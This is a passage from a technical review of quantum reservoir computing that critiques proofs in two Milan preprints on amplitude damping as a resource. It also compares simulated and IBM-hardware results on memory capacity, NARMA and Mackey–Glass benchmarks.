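If a reservoir's channel $\Phi$ has this property for every input, with the same $r$, then after a long enough run the reservoir's state depends only on the inputs, not on its starting state. This is called the echo state property. The reservoir also has fading memory.

Forgetting the start is not enough, because the reservoir could forget the inputs as well. Martínez-Peña and Ortega prove that a contractive reservoir has a constant output, with its state fixed at $I/d$ for every input series, if and only if its channel is unital for every input. Their proof writes the state as a Bloch vector $v$, which lists $4^N-1$ numbers for $N$ qubits. Each step then has the form

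$$v_t = A(x_t)\,v_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

where the matrix $A$ shrinks the old vector and $b$ adds something new. The maximally mixed state is $v = 0$. A unital channel leaves it there, so $b$ must be zero, and repeated shrinking takes every other vector to zero too. In the one-qubit example, $A$ is $(1-g)\cos x$ and $b$ is $g\cos x$. Damping supplies the term that keeps the reservoir from dying out.

Non-unital noise doesn't guarantee a useful reservoir either. In a more general theorem, Martínez-Peña and Ortega show that a contractive reservoir has a constant output whenever some state stays fixed under all inputs, even if that state is not the maximally mixed one. They illustrate this with a single qubit that loses energy while the input controls a magnetic field. If the field points along the vertical axis, the qubit always ends in its lowest-energy state, whatever the input. If it points along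 a horizontal axis, the probability of finding the qubit in its higher-energy state settles at

$$\frac{h^2}{\gamma^2+2h^2}$$

where $h$ is the strength of the field and $\gamma$ the rate of energy loss. This equals one third when the two are equal and approaches one half in a strong field, so the final state carries information about the input. The Milan circuit encodes its inputs as rotations about a horizontal axis and so belongs with the second case.

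In *Harnessing Dephasing for Quantum Reservoir Computing with a Minimum Complexity Architecture*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to many coupled qubits. In their model, noise acts continuously while horizontal fields carry the input. With dephasing (phase damping) alone, the reservoir has the echo state property and fading memory, but under a steady input it always ends in the maximally mixed state. When they add energy loss on every qubit, two inputs whose horizontal fields differ at every qubit lead to different final states. Their theorem covers a wide range of couplings and any number of qubits. It doesn't apply directly to the Milan circuit, which alternates separate gates with measurements.

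In their supplement, Monzani and colleagues quote Martínez-Peña and Ortega's theorem but drop one of its conditions. The original requires the channel to shrink only differences between states, whereas their version requires it to shrink everything. No channel can do that, because every channel leaves at least one state unchanged, so their version, taken literally, applies to no reservoir. The omission doesn't affect how they use the result.

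### The universality theorem

Monzani and colleagues also prove that their type of network is universal. This means that for any target with fading memory, and any desired accuracy, some network in the family approximates the target that closely. They start from a theorem that Monzani and Prati had published earlier, which applies to a family of reservoirs with inputs between 0 and 1. The family must meet three conditions:

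1. Every reservoir in it has fading memory.
2. For any two different input series, at least one reservoir in the family gives different outputs.
3. Adding or multiplying the outputs of two reservoirs gives the output of another reservoir in the family.

The theorem's proof uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. In its best-known case, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, finite interval as closely as desired. Here, reservoir outputs replace the polynomial's variable, and whole input series replace the points on the interval. The set of series is compact under the distance that discounts old inputs, and compactness is the property of the interval that the Stone–Weierstrass theorem requires.

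The third condition is the easiest to meet. Spatial multiplexing satisfies it by running two separate reservoirs on the same inputs and adding or multiplying their readouts. Monzani and colleagues rely on the noise being strictly contractive for the first condition and non-unital for the second, but their proofs for both conditions have gaps.

### Gaps in the contractivity proof

Phase damping is not strictly contractive, contrary to the conclusion of the appendix on contractivity. If one qubit is in state 0 and another is in state 1, phase damping leaves both unchanged, so the distance between their states remains 1.

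The error is in the calculation of the trace norm. The calculation treats phase damping as a bit flip, an operation that sometimes swaps 0 and 1, and then sets the contribution of the swapped part to zero. A swap preserves distances, so this contribution is as large as the original difference times the probability of a swap. Even a bit flip isn't strictly contractive, because it doesn't move the two opposite points on its axis.

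They also argue that strictly contractive channels are dense among all channels, meaning that one exists arbitrarily close to any given channel. They conclude that, with finite measurement precision, one may assume that any noise is strictly contractive. But the nearby channel can have an $r$ arbitrarily close to 1, so this assumption gives no upper bound on how many steps the reservoir needs to forget its initial state.

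Amplitude damping is strictly contractive, but the printed proof doesn't establish this. It splits the difference between two states into two parts and shows that noise of strength $g$ leaves them with at most $1-g/2$ and $g/2$ of the original length. It then takes the larger figure as the overall bound. The two figures should be added instead, and their sum is 1, which doesn't guarantee contraction.

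A correct proof uses the Bloch sphere, where amplitude damping multiplies horizontal differences between states by $\sqrt{1-g}$ and vertical ones by $1-g$. At $g = 0.152$, no difference keeps more than 92% of its length. The induced damping gate has the same 92% limit at $\vartheta = 0.8$. *Input-dependence in quantum reservoir computing* (2024) also uses the fact that combining a strictly contractive channel with any other channel gives another strictly contractive channel. The rotations and measurements therefore can't undo the shrinkage.

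The appendix calls the extension to several qubits trivial. The result does extend for amplitude damping, but the worst-case contraction is much weaker. With seven qubits and $g = 0.152$, the states 0000000 and 1111111 are at distance 1 before the damping and $1 - 0.152^7$, or about 0.999998, after it. The distance falls faster over later steps, so the contraction factor for a single step is almost useless for estimating how long the memory lasts.

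### Gaps in the separation proof

To show that different inputs give different outputs, Monzani and colleagues look for a state that one step of rotation and amplitude damping leaves unchanged, and that depends on the input. Writing $\mathcal{E}$ for the damping, they need a solution of

$$\rho = \mathcal{E}\big(U(x)\,\rho\,U^\dagger(x)\big)$$

and they give it as

$$\rho^* = U^\dagger(x)\,|0\rangle\langle 0|\,U(x)$$

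This state doesn't satisfy the equation, because one step changes it. The rotation takes it to state 0, and the damping leaves it there. At $x = 0.3$, for instance, the proposed state has a height of 0.96 in the Bloch sphere, and one step moves it to 1.

A correct solution does exist. Since amplitude damping is strictly contractive, the combined step has exactly one fixed state. For one qubit and an RX rotation, solving the equation gives a height of

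$$z^* = \frac{g\,(1-k\cos x)}{1-(k+k^2)\cos x+k^3}, \qquad k=\sqrt{1-g}$$

At $g = 0.152$, this is about 0.20 for $x = 0.3$ and 0.13 for $x = 0.5$.

The proof also leaves out the measurement, even though the paper's main argument is that measurement causes the loss. With the measurement restored, and the noise acting just before it as in the 2024 model, the average settles at

$$m^* = \frac{g}{1-(1-g)\cos x}$$

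or about 0.80 and 0.59 for the same two inputs. The fixed state again depends on the input, so the lemma's conclusion survives for one qubit.

A further gap is that having a fixed state for each constant input isn't enough to separate two arbitrary series. The authors consider series that differ at a single moment and assume that the circuit is in a suitable state when the difference arrives. But in a running reservoir, earlier inputs determine that state.

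The sum for $m_t$ given above closes this gap by showing that any two different input series give different outputs for at least some damping strength. If one-qubit reservoirs with every damping strength between 0 and 1 gave the same output for two series, the two sums would be power series in $1-g$ that agree over a whole interval, so their coefficients would be equal. The latest cosines would therefore agree, then the products of the latest two, and so on back through the series. Different inputs between 0 and 1 have different, positive cosines, so the two series would have to be identical.

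With this repair, the universality theorem holds for a family built from one-qubit reservoirs with ideal damping. If the inputs include both positive and negative values, they must be shifted first, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same cosine. An ordinary computer can reproduce each of these reservoirs with a single line of arithmetic per step, so universality is not evidence that the quantum version can do something an ordinary computer can't.

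### What universality leaves open for seven qubits

Universality is a property of the whole family, which contains networks of every size. A more accurate approximation may need more reservoirs, higher-order products of their outputs and more shots, and the theorem sets no limit on any of these. Similarly, polynomials can approximate any continuous curve, but a cubic polynomial often fits badly. The Milan experiments use one chain of at most seven qubits with the same damping angle on each. No theorem in either preprint bounds the error of that circuit on any task.

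The reservoir's readout has a known limit. Song and colleagues use a measure called information processing capacity, which is defined over a complete set of mutually uncorrelated functions of the past inputs. The capacity for each function is the share of its variation that the best weighted sum of the reservoir's signals can reproduce. These shares can't add up to more than the number of independent signals.

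A readout with 63 signals can thus reproduce at most 63 such functions perfectly, or a larger number in part. Changing the damping can redistribute this capacity between recent and older inputs, or between simple recall and nonlinear functions, but can't raise the limit. A finite number of shots lowers the usable capacity further, because some signals are too faint to measure.

### Other theory on non-unital noise

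The Milan team also says that non-unital noise enriches the reservoir's dynamics by letting it explore more states. The argument about distance doesn't prove this, because quantum channels never increase the distance between two states. *On the question of noise as a resource in quantum computing* (Montes, Borondo and Carlo, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation for a similar effect. It applies amplitude damping to one qubit, then uses a rule to assign each resulting mixed state a representative pure state, which lies on the surface of the Bloch sphere.

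Together, damping and this rule expand areas on the surface. Montes and colleagues calculate the local expansion and the threshold beyond which the map expands overall. They also combine amplitude damping with a set of gates that can build any quantum computation. Within a certain range of parameters, the final states approach a Haar-like distribution, one spread evenly over all pure states, faster than they do without the noise.

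This benefit differs from the one in the Milan argument, where damping preserves a trace of the input. The expansion depends on the rule that returns mixed states to the surface, a mathematical step that the Milan circuit doesn't perform. A more even spread of states also doesn't necessarily improve a reservoir. If the states were spread evenly regardless of the input, the average readings would again contain no information about it.

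Two IBM researchers, Shtanko and Sharma, prove a more general result in *Complexity of Local Quantum Circuits under Nonunital Noise* (2024). They show that in circuits whose gates act on neighbouring qubits, with noise after every gate, non-unital noise and ancilla qubits can together produce an approximate reset to state 0. They adapt a "quantum refrigerator", an algorithm that cools some qubits by concentrating disorder in others. If the noise is weak enough, a circuit with these resets can simulate a noiseless one with an overhead that grows only logarithmically.

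The noise pulls the qubits towards a particular state, and the closer that state is to the maximally mixed one, the weaker the noise must be. The method cannot use purely unital noise.

The result suggests that a machine's own energy loss could in principle supply the fresh ancillas that the Milan algorithm now gets from deliberate resets. This would require extra qubits and cooling operations, and noise below the theorem's threshold.

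## What the simulations found

No theorem gives the accuracy of a seven-qubit reservoir on a given task, so the case for damping rests largely on simulations. In *Taking advantage of noise in quantum reservoir computing*, Domingo, Carlo and Borondo (2023) made an early comparison of the three kinds of noise, on a task that did not involve time series. They passed the ground state of a lithium hydride molecule through random quantum circuits, with simulated noise after every gate, and used the final readings to predict the energy of the molecule's first excited state. Phase damping and depolarising noise always made the predictions worse. Amplitude damping improved them if the noise was weak and the circuit short. For example, with an error probability of 0.0005 per gate, circuits with amplitude damping beat noiseless ones up to about 135 gates.

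To explain this, Domingo and colleagues describe a state by the averages of all possible products of measurements on its qubits. Phase damping and depolarising noise never enlarge these averages, so an average of zero stays at zero. Amplitude damping can change that. Let $a$ be the average of a product that includes $Z$ on the damped qubit, and $a'$ the average of the same product without that $Z$. Damping of strength $p$ has the effect

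$$a \;\to\; (1-p)\,a + p\,a'$$

which can give a nonzero result even when $a$ is zero. The noise therefore creates new signals, much as extra gates would. This benefit differs from the one in the Milan argument, since these circuits had no repeated measurements whose effect the damping could offset. Domingo and colleagues expected time series to benefit too, but left that for later work.

### The benchmarks and their scores

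Memory capacity measures how well a reservoir retains its inputs. The readout learns to reproduce the input from $d$ steps ago, and the score is the squared correlation between its output $y$ and the true value $\hat{y}_t = u_{t-d}$:

$$MC_d = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}^2(y,\hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(y)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}$$

A score of 1 means perfect recall and 0 means none. The two-node reservoir from the introduction scores about 0.94 for a delay of one step and 0.06 for two steps. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (Wringe, Trefzer and Stepney, 2024), a review of the field's tests, describes the usual procedure, which is to draw the inputs at random and add up the scores for all delays. The Milan group instead averages over a fixed number of delays, so its overall scores stay near or below 1.

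The formula in the preprint by Ricci and colleagues lacks the square on the covariance. This must be a misprint, because without the square, perfect recall of their benchmark input would score about 800.

NARMA-p, short for nonlinear autoregressive moving average, is a test of memory and nonlinearity together. A fixed rule generates the target from the inputs and from the target's own past:

$$y_{t+1} = \alpha\,y_t + \beta\,y_t\sum_{i=0}^{p-1} y_{t-i} + \gamma\,u_{t-p+1}\,u_t + \delta$$

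The reservoir must produce $y$ from the inputs $u$ alone. The term with $\gamma$ multiplies the present input by the one $p-1$ steps earlier, so a reservoir must in principle both remember inputs and multiply them. Both Milan preprints omit the factor $y_t$ in front of the sum. Their code presumably includes it, because Ricci and colleagues show bounded targets up to $p = 18$, and without the factor these would grow without limit from $p = 14$ onwards.

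The third benchmark is the Mackey–Glass equation, which began as a model of white blood cell counts:

$$x'(t) = \frac{\beta\,q}{1+q^n} - \gamma\,x(t), \qquad q = x(t-\tau)$$

The rate of change depends on $q$, the value a time $\tau$ earlier. Wringe and colleagues report that with the usual settings $\beta = 0.2$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, the solution is chaotic when $\tau$ exceeds about 16.8. Ricci and colleagues use $\tau = 17$, which is only just above this threshold, though they call it well within the chaotic range.

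For NARMA and Mackey–Glass, the usual score is the normalised mean square error, or NMSE:

$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2}{\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - \mu)^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the target, $y$ the prediction and $\mu$ the target's mean. A perfect prediction scores 0, and always predicting the mean scores 1.

### Adding noise to a simulated circuit

In their 2024 study, Monzani and colleagues simulated seven qubits processing 200 inputs, with 100,000 shots per run. They discarded the first 10 steps and tested on the last 60. They applied amplitude damping, phase damping and depolarising noise separately, each at 100 strengths, and measured memory capacity and the error on NARMA-2, NARMA-5 and NARMA-8.

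Only amplitude damping improved the results, raising the memory capacity and lowering the NARMA errors. The two unital kinds of noise, which can't move the qubits away from the maximally mixed state, made both worse. The best damping strength was between about 0.02 and 0.03 for most tests, though the NARMA-8 example used 0.014. These values are approximate because the team smoothed its curves over ten neighbouring strengths.

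The researchers also varied how many of the seven qubits they measured, but the best scores hardly changed. Measuring all seven made the choice of damping strength less critical, because performance stayed acceptable up to about 0.1. With fewer measured qubits, performance deteriorated soon after the damping passed its optimum.

Without noise, the circuit followed its NARMA target for about 50 steps and then stopped responding. The test began around step 140, so it compared a working reservoir with one that had stopped working long before. On a series of 40 or 50 steps, the advantage of damping might have been small or absent.

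The failure at 50 steps also suggests that the code enlarges the inputs before encoding them, since rotations of at most 0.1 would take much longer to erase the signal.

Monzani and colleagues also simulated the circuit with a noise model of IBM's Osaka machine, which mixes energy loss with other errors. The reservoir did slightly worse than with the best pure amplitude damping but much better than without noise. At least in simulation, the harmful errors didn't cancel the benefit of the energy loss.

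Unital noise isn't harmful in every design. *Feedback-enhanced quantum reservoir computing with weak measurements* (2025) describes a reservoir that uses gentler measurements without feeding the results back into the circuit. A small amount of depolarising noise slightly improved its memory score, perhaps by changing how quickly it forgot old inputs. With feedback added, performance fell steadily as the noise increased. The Milan result therefore applies to reservoirs that measure their qubits fully and never reset them, where too little forgetting is not the problem.

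### Replacing the noise with induced damping

Ricci and colleagues first checked that their gate worked as intended. Both the gate and ordinary amplitude damping kept the qubits away from the maximally mixed state over 40 steps with random inputs, averaged over 10 runs. The team then ran the benchmarks on seven simulated qubits, with 50,000 shots and 12 repetitions of each experiment.

The best damping angle was about $\vartheta = 0.8$, where the network had both its highest memory capacity and its lowest average error on the NARMA tasks with $p$ up to 20. The researchers conclude that memory capacity is a reliable guide to performance, though they checked this only on NARMA. If it holds for other tasks, one memory test could replace a separate tuning search for each task.

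The researchers had to find the angle by trial, and the two Milan studies suggest how much the best damping can vary. If the noise in the 2024 simulations acted once per step, as one of the preprint's equations implies, the best damping was 2–3% per step, compared with 15% in the later circuit. Damping of 2.5% halves the trace of an earlier input in about 27 steps, while damping of 15.2% halves it in about four. But the preprint's text says the noise acts after every gate. If each qubit passed through four gates per step, a strength of 0.03 would amount to about 11% damping per step, and the best values in the two studies would be fairly close.

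Tuning by simulation is practical for seven qubits, but it won't work for registers too large to simulate, which are the ones that might offer a quantum advantage. For those, researchers would have to do the tuning on the quantum computer itself or find a tuning rule that carries over from smaller circuits.

The preprint also doesn't mention separate data for choosing the angle. If the team chose it by the score on the 50 test steps, the reported errors are somewhat too low. A fixed formula generates the NARMA input, so the 12 repetitions probably differ only in their random measurement outcomes. If so, their spread shows the effect of shot noise, but not how well the network would do on a different series.

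Ricci and colleagues describe the NARMA reconstruction as almost perfect up to $p = 9$. Beyond that, up to $p = 18$, the output scatters around the target but still follows its peaks and troughs.

For the Mackey–Glass series, the network received one value at a time and predicted the next. The team trained it on 1,300 steps and tested it on 500. The preprint plots the forecast against the true values but gives no error figure and no simpler forecast for comparison.

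The comparison matters because the samples are only $10^{-2}$ apart. If that spacing is in the equation's own units of time, the value changes by less than 0.0015 between samples, which is below the random error of a 50,000-shot average. Repeating the present value would then be an almost perfect forecast. The 2,000 samples would also cover only 20 units of time, barely more than the delay of 17 and too short for chaos to make much difference. In the usual test, according to Wringe and colleagues, samples are one unit apart and the reservoir predicts 84 steps ahead.

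*Optimizing quantum noise-induced reservoir computing for nonlinear and chaotic time series prediction* (Fry, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2023) had already compared a simulated reservoir with a naive forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the present one. The reservoir had 32 qubits and programmed noise in the form of random resets to 0. It predicted Mackey–Glass values from those one delay earlier, for delays of 19 and 25. Its squared error was about a tenth of the naive forecast's for the shorter delay and a fifth for the longer one.

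### Pairs, triples and entanglement

Ricci and colleagues also tested whether the readout benefits from the joint averages of pairs and triples of qubits. They used 12 input series and circuits of three, five and seven qubits, all with $\vartheta = 0.8$. Adding pairs clearly improved the memory capacity of the CNOT circuit. Adding triples didn't improve it further, but did help in the Toffoli circuit.

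The team concludes that quantum correlations improve the network's memory. For the CNOT circuit, ordinary arithmetic explains why pairs help. Count each reading as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $f_i$ be $-1$ if the damping and the new input together flipped qubit $i$ since its last reading, and $+1$ otherwise. The CNOT from the previous qubit in the chain then gives

$$Z_i^{\text{new}} = Z_{i-1}^{\text{new}}\, f_i\, Z_i^{\text{old}}$$

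Multiplying both sides by $Z_{i-1}^{\text{new}}$, whose square is 1, gives

$$Z_{i-1}^{\text{new}}\, Z_i^{\text{new}} = f_i\, Z_i^{\text{old}}$$

Multiplying two neighbouring readings thus undoes the CNOT. The product recovers the second qubit's previous reading, apart from any flip since then, so the readout can directly use older information that the single readings mix together. The same relation holds for ordinary bits, which fits the earlier finding that random numbers can reproduce the CNOT circuit exactly.

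For a Toffoli gate with qubits 1 and 2 as controls, the target's new value in the same notation is

$$Z_3^{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,Z_3\,(1 + Z_1 + Z_2 - Z_1 Z_2)$$

The last term is a product of three readings, so it makes sense that triple averages carry extra information here. This formula also holds for ordinary bits. The Toffoli circuit can produce interference that the CNOT circuit can't, but the memory scores don't show whether interference contributes anything.

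Removing the entangling gates wouldn't show whether entanglement itself is useful, because the gates are also needed to make the qubits behave differently from one another. Every qubit receives the same rotation and the same damping, so without the gates all seven would have the same average, and the pair and triple averages would be its square and cube.

Fry and colleagues made a more direct comparison between two versions of their reservoir. In one, the gates entangled qubits only in separate pairs, which an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. In the other, the gates linked the whole register in a chain. The chain did better on NARMA-5, but the two versions performed about equally well on NARMA-2, NARMA-10 and Mackey–Glass, so the team chose the simpler one. More entanglement therefore helped little on the kind of benchmarks the Milan group uses.

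### Why the two papers' errors don't compare

It would be useful to know whether induced damping beats the best native noise in simulation. The published scores can't answer this, because almost every part of the procedure changed between the two studies:

| | Monzani and colleagues | Ricci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input rotations | About two axes | About one axis |
| Signals in the readout | Up to 7 | 7, 28 or 63 |
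| NARMA coefficients $\alpha, \beta, \gamma, \delta$ | 0.4, 0.1, 1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.05, 1.5, 0.1 |
| NMSE divides by | The sum of the squared targets | The sum of squared deviations from the mean |
| Delays in the memory score | 1 to 10 | 0 to 20 |
| Shots | 100,000 | 50,000 |

The different coefficients alone make "NARMA-5" a different target in each paper. The two definitions of the NMSE make an even larger difference. For a target with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a flat line at the mean scores 1 under the later definition but only 0.0025 under the earlier one, although it captures none of the series' variation.

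Fry and colleagues normalize their benchmark errors in two ways. Their naive forecast for NARMA-2 has an error of 0.0000065 when they divide by the squared targets and 0.26 when they divide by the variance, about 40,000 times as much. For NARMA-10 the factor is about 600, so no single conversion works for every task.

The memory scores aren't directly comparable either, because the later study includes a delay of zero, which rewards the network for reproducing the input it has just received, and delays of 11 to 20 steps, which are normally harder. A fair comparison would test both kinds of damping on the same circuit, with the same readout and series.

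### Smooth inputs and other weaknesses of the tests

NARMA has drawn criticism as a benchmark even in its standard form. Wringe and colleagues advise caution because the series sometimes diverges and researchers use many different coefficients. The target's range also changes with $p$, so comparing errors across different values of $p$ is problematic. Ricci and colleagues make this comparison when they plot the error against $p$ and average it over the tasks. Wringe and colleagues recommend information processing capacity instead, which takes more computation but separates memory from nonlinearity.

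The standard NARMA-10 test uses independent random inputs between 0 and 0.5, as in *Performance boost of time-delay reservoir computing by non-resonant clock cycle* (2019). No input contains information about another, so the reservoir has to store each one. Even in this form, the task depends more on memory than on nonlinearity. *A 103-TOPS/mm$^2$ Integrated Photonic Computing Engine Enabling Next-Generation Reservoir Computing* (2024) gives 0.16 as the lowest NMSE possible for a reservoir with no nonlinearity, which means a weighted sum of past inputs can account for 84% of the target's variation.

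Both Milan studies use a smooth input instead:

$$u_t = 0.1\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi\cdot 2.11\,t}{200}\right)\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi\cdot 3.73\,t}{200}\right)\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi\cdot 4.11\,t}{200}\right)$$

The input is a product of three sines, which equals a sum of four sines with periods of about 116, 80, 35 and 20 steps. It therefore changes slowly, and in exact arithmetic any eight successive values determine every other value as a weighted sum. A reservoir that stored only the last eight inputs could reproduce the input from 20 or 100 steps ago, although random measurement errors would limit this in practice.

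A reservoir with no memory can also score well on such a series. If its only signal were the present input, over a long run it would score 0.97 for a delay of one step, because successive inputs are so similar, and 0.40 on average over delays of 1 to 10. With independent random inputs, it would score zero for all these delays.

Ricci and colleagues may have measured the Milan memory scores on sine inputs, in which case the scores can't be compared with memory capacities measured on random inputs. They say that the memory and NARMA tasks can share one recording, which suggests that they used the sine series for both. But they also mention 12 different input series without saying how these differ.

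Smooth inputs make the NARMA task easier too. The product of two inputs contributes at most 0.015 to the target in Ricci and colleagues' version, compared with up to 0.375 in the standard test, and the delayed input in that product is partly predictable from recent ones. The near-perfect results up to $p = 9$ therefore don't show that the network remembers nine steps. This doesn't undermine the comparison between damped and undamped circuits, because the undamped circuit failed with the same inputs.

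Fry and colleagues provide a useful check, because they trained on nearly the same kind of sine series but measured memory with random inputs. Their 12-qubit reservoir accounted for about 95% of the variation in NARMA-10. That figure is probably too high, because they tuned 42 noise settings on the same 20 steps they used for the final score. The naive forecast, which uses the previous target value but no reservoir, accounted for 64%. The reservoir's memory capacity, summed over all delays, was only 4.7, equivalent to fewer than five perfectly remembered inputs.

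## What the runs on IBM quantum computers found

Researchers first used the noise of IBM's quantum computers as a reservoir in 2020. They ran circuits of up to 12 qubits on two machines, Melbourne and Toronto. Melbourne, which they thought was noisier, did better on every NARMA task. This suggests that a noisier machine may make a better reservoir, but the two machines differ in too many other ways to be sure.

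### Early tests of native noise

Kubota, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum Noise-Induced Reservoir Computing*, tested the idea with a circuit that can't work without noise. Every qubit starts on the equator of the Bloch sphere, and the input gates keep its average reading at zero for any input, so any information in the readings must come from the noise. In their simulations of four qubits, amplitude damping made the readings depend reproducibly on past inputs. Phase damping, depolarising noise and random bit flips, each applied alone, left the readings at zero.

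They then ran 12 qubits on four IBM machines, with 200 random inputs, 8,192 shots for each step and ten repetitions. They measured information processing capacity, which can't exceed 12 for a readout with 12 signals. The Manhattan machine, which they tried at two positions on the chip, had the highest two-qubit gate errors (1.6% to 2.6%, against 0.7% to 1% on the others) and the highest capacity. The capacity row in their results table seems to contradict this, but it fits the text if it lists the machines alphabetically instead of in the order of the headings. On that reading, Manhattan scored between 0.57 and 1.04 and the others between 0.18 and 0.36. The best machine reached less than a tenth of the possible capacity, and its memory went back about two steps.

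The correlation between errors and capacity depends almost entirely on Manhattan, which also had a different type of processor from the other three. Gate error rates also combine damping with every other fault. When the inputs ranged from −1 to 1, some machines responded in ways that simulations of pure damping didn't reproduce, so other noise must have contributed. *Quantum Reservoir Computing* (2026), a review of the field, warns that noise that helps with one task isn't necessarily a general computational resource.

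These experiments also restarted the circuit for every reading, so there were no repeated measurements for the damping to offset. They support the idea that energy loss can make a circuit respond to its inputs, but they don't test the Milan team's main argument.

### The Milan run on Brisbane

Monzani and colleagues tested that argument on Brisbane, a 127-qubit IBM machine. They measured seven qubits at each of 80 steps and collected 13,500 shots, in 90 jobs of five circuits with 30 shots each. They repeated the experiment five times and plotted the average prediction for NARMA-2, NARMA-5 and NARMA-8. The fit worsened as the tasks required longer memory. The team reports that Brisbane did considerably better than a noiseless simulation. They had no noiseless hardware run for comparison, because a real machine's noise can't be switched off.

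To add more noise, the researchers split each rotation into four smaller ones. Simulations had suggested four as a compromise between adding noise and staying within the limit on operations. Splitting can't have added noise to the half of the rotations that were about the Z axis, because IBM's machines carry these out by adjusting the phase of later pulses, which takes no time and causes no error. *Readout Error Mitigation for Mid-Circuit Measurements and Feedforward* (2024) explains this for processors of the same family.

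Only the rotations about the X axis take time. Each usually needs two pulses, and *Randomized Benchmarking Protocol for Dynamic Circuits* (2024) gives 60 nanoseconds for a single-qubit gate on a similar processor. The three extra rotations would then add about 0.36 microseconds to a step. In that time, a typical Brisbane qubit in state 1 has a 0.17% chance of falling to 0. Even this small effect occurs only if the compiler doesn't merge the four rotations back into one.

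Monzani and colleagues attribute the poor performance overall to error rates that are now too low, and the decline at NARMA-8 to the unital part of the noise. Both explanations could be true, but the remedy for the first problem would be more damping, while the remedy for the second would be less noise of other kinds.

### How much damping the machines provide

The damping that a qubit undergoes during one step can be estimated as

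$$g = 1 - e^{-t/T_1}$$

where $t$ is the duration of the step and $T_1$ the relaxation time, after which about 37% of qubits that started in state 1 are still there. A related time, $T_2$, describes how long a qubit keeps the relation between its 0 part and its 1 part. The Milan preprints give none of these times, but other users of the same machines recorded them.

Brisbane's relaxation time and error rates come from *Identifying Bottlenecks of NISQ-friendly HHL algorithms* (2024), and the durations of a measurement and a two-qubit gate come from *Achieving speedup in Dark Matter search experiments with a transmon-based NISQ algorithm* (2026). Most of the figures for Torino, the machine used in the later Milan experiment, come from *Measurement-based Simulation of Geometric Gates in Topological Qubits on NISQ Devices* (2025). The gate duration for Torino comes from *Ensemble Engineering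 to Overcome Destructive Cancellation in Quantum Measurements* (2026), which used an IBM machine with the same type of two-qubit gate and the same measurement time.

| | Brisbane | Torino |
|---|---|---|
| Median $T_1$ | 218 µs | 185 µs |
| Median $T_2$ | 130 µs | 134 µs |
| Two-qubit gate error | 0.8% | 0.37% |
| Readout error | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Duration of a measurement | 1.3 µs | 1.56 µs |
| Duration of a two-qubit gate | 0.66 µs | 0.068 µs |
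| Estimated duration of a step | 3.1–5.7 µs | 2.3 µs |
| Estimated native damping per step | 1.4–2.6% | 1.2% |
| Induced damping per step | none | 8.7% or 15.2% |

The range for Brisbane depends on whether its CNOT gates ran in two parallel layers or in a chain of six. The Torino estimate is for a chain of six without the damping gates. The induced damping is thus about 7 to 12 times as strong as the native damping. Adding the damping gates and an ancilla reset might lengthen a Torino step to about 4.3 microseconds, which would raise the native damping to 2.3%.

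These are estimates for typical qubits, and the preprints don't say which qubits the team used. In *Ensemble Engineering*, relaxation times ranged from 94 to 292 microseconds among the qubits in use. On Torino, that range would put native damping between 0.8% and 2.4% per step. Native damping also changes over time. *Quantum-Computer-Based Verification of Quantum Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation* (2024) reported a median relaxation time of 168 microseconds on Torino, which gives damping of 1.4% per step. It also reported a two-qubit gate error of 0.46%.

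Ricci and colleagues say that the older machines had greater damping. The estimates of damping over a whole step are consistent with this, but the difference comes from Brisbane's slower gates, since its qubits held their energy slightly longer than Torino's.

If the best damping in the team's simulations was 2–3% per step, Brisbane's damping was already close to that and the explanation fails. If the simulated noise acted after every gate, the best value would be nearer 11%, and Brisbane's damping was well below that, so the explanation could still hold. However, the reservoir worked well in a simulation with the noise model of Osaka, a machine from the same processor family as Brisbane, which counts against the explanation.

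Differences between the simulation and the hardware run probably explain part of the poor result. The hardware run had about an eighth as many shots and less than half as many steps as the simulation. Some faults of real machines, such as interference between neighbouring qubits and changes in calibration, are also hard to capture in noise models.

The one-qubit model used earlier shows why a circuit that relies on weak native damping is more vulnerable to other noise. For constant inputs of 0.3 and 0.5, the average readings are 0.13 apart with native damping of 1.2% and 0.24 apart with induced damping of 15.2%. If each step also has a 3% chance of depolarising the qubit, the gaps shrink to 0.07 and 0.19, so the circuit with native damping loses nearly half of its signal, while the one with induced damping loses about a fifth.

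### Native noise on a newer machine

Yasuda and colleagues tested native noise on Kingston, a more recent IBM machine with 156 qubits. They compared their reservoir, which measures ancillas during the run, with the older method of restarting the circuit for each reading. Each method used 12 reservoir qubits, 8,192 shots and ten trials. They report that both fit the NARMA targets with small deviations.

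Their error measure divides by the squared targets, so small numbers can be misleading. The formulas they give for the inputs and targets make it possible to calculate what a flat line at the target's average would score on the same 20 test steps:

| Task | Restarting for each reading | Measuring during the run | Flat line |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARMA-2 | 0.000015 | 0.000007 | 0.000025 |
| NARMA-5 | 0.0038 | 0.0011 | 0.0014 |
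| NARMA-10 | 0.0064 | 0.0020 | 0.0017 |

Both methods beat the flat line on NARMA-2. Only measuring during the run beats it on NARMA-5, by about a fifth, and neither method beats it on NARMA-10. This agrees with Ricci and colleagues' view that native noise had given reasonable results only for NARMA-2. It also shows that a newer machine still has enough useful noise for the easiest task.

Yasuda and colleagues then varied how strongly the ancillas were coupled to the reservoir qubits. An intermediate strength gave the lowest error and roughly the highest capacity, so adjusting the measurements can tune a native-noise reservoir to some extent. The regression still worked to some degree without any coupling in the circuit, and the researchers suspect that interference between neighbouring qubits carried the signal. This makes it harder to attribute a good fit on hardware to one mechanism.

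Using more qubits didn't help either. The researchers ran a version with 90 reservoir qubits and 30 ancillas on four types of machine, and it did no better than the smaller one.

### Torino with and without induced damping

Ricci and colleagues ran their experiment five times on the 133-qubit Torino machine, with and without induced damping. This comparison is the most direct evidence for the algorithm on real hardware, because the machine and the task were the same in both cases. The team used the CNOT version of the circuit because IBM's service limited the number of entangling gates.

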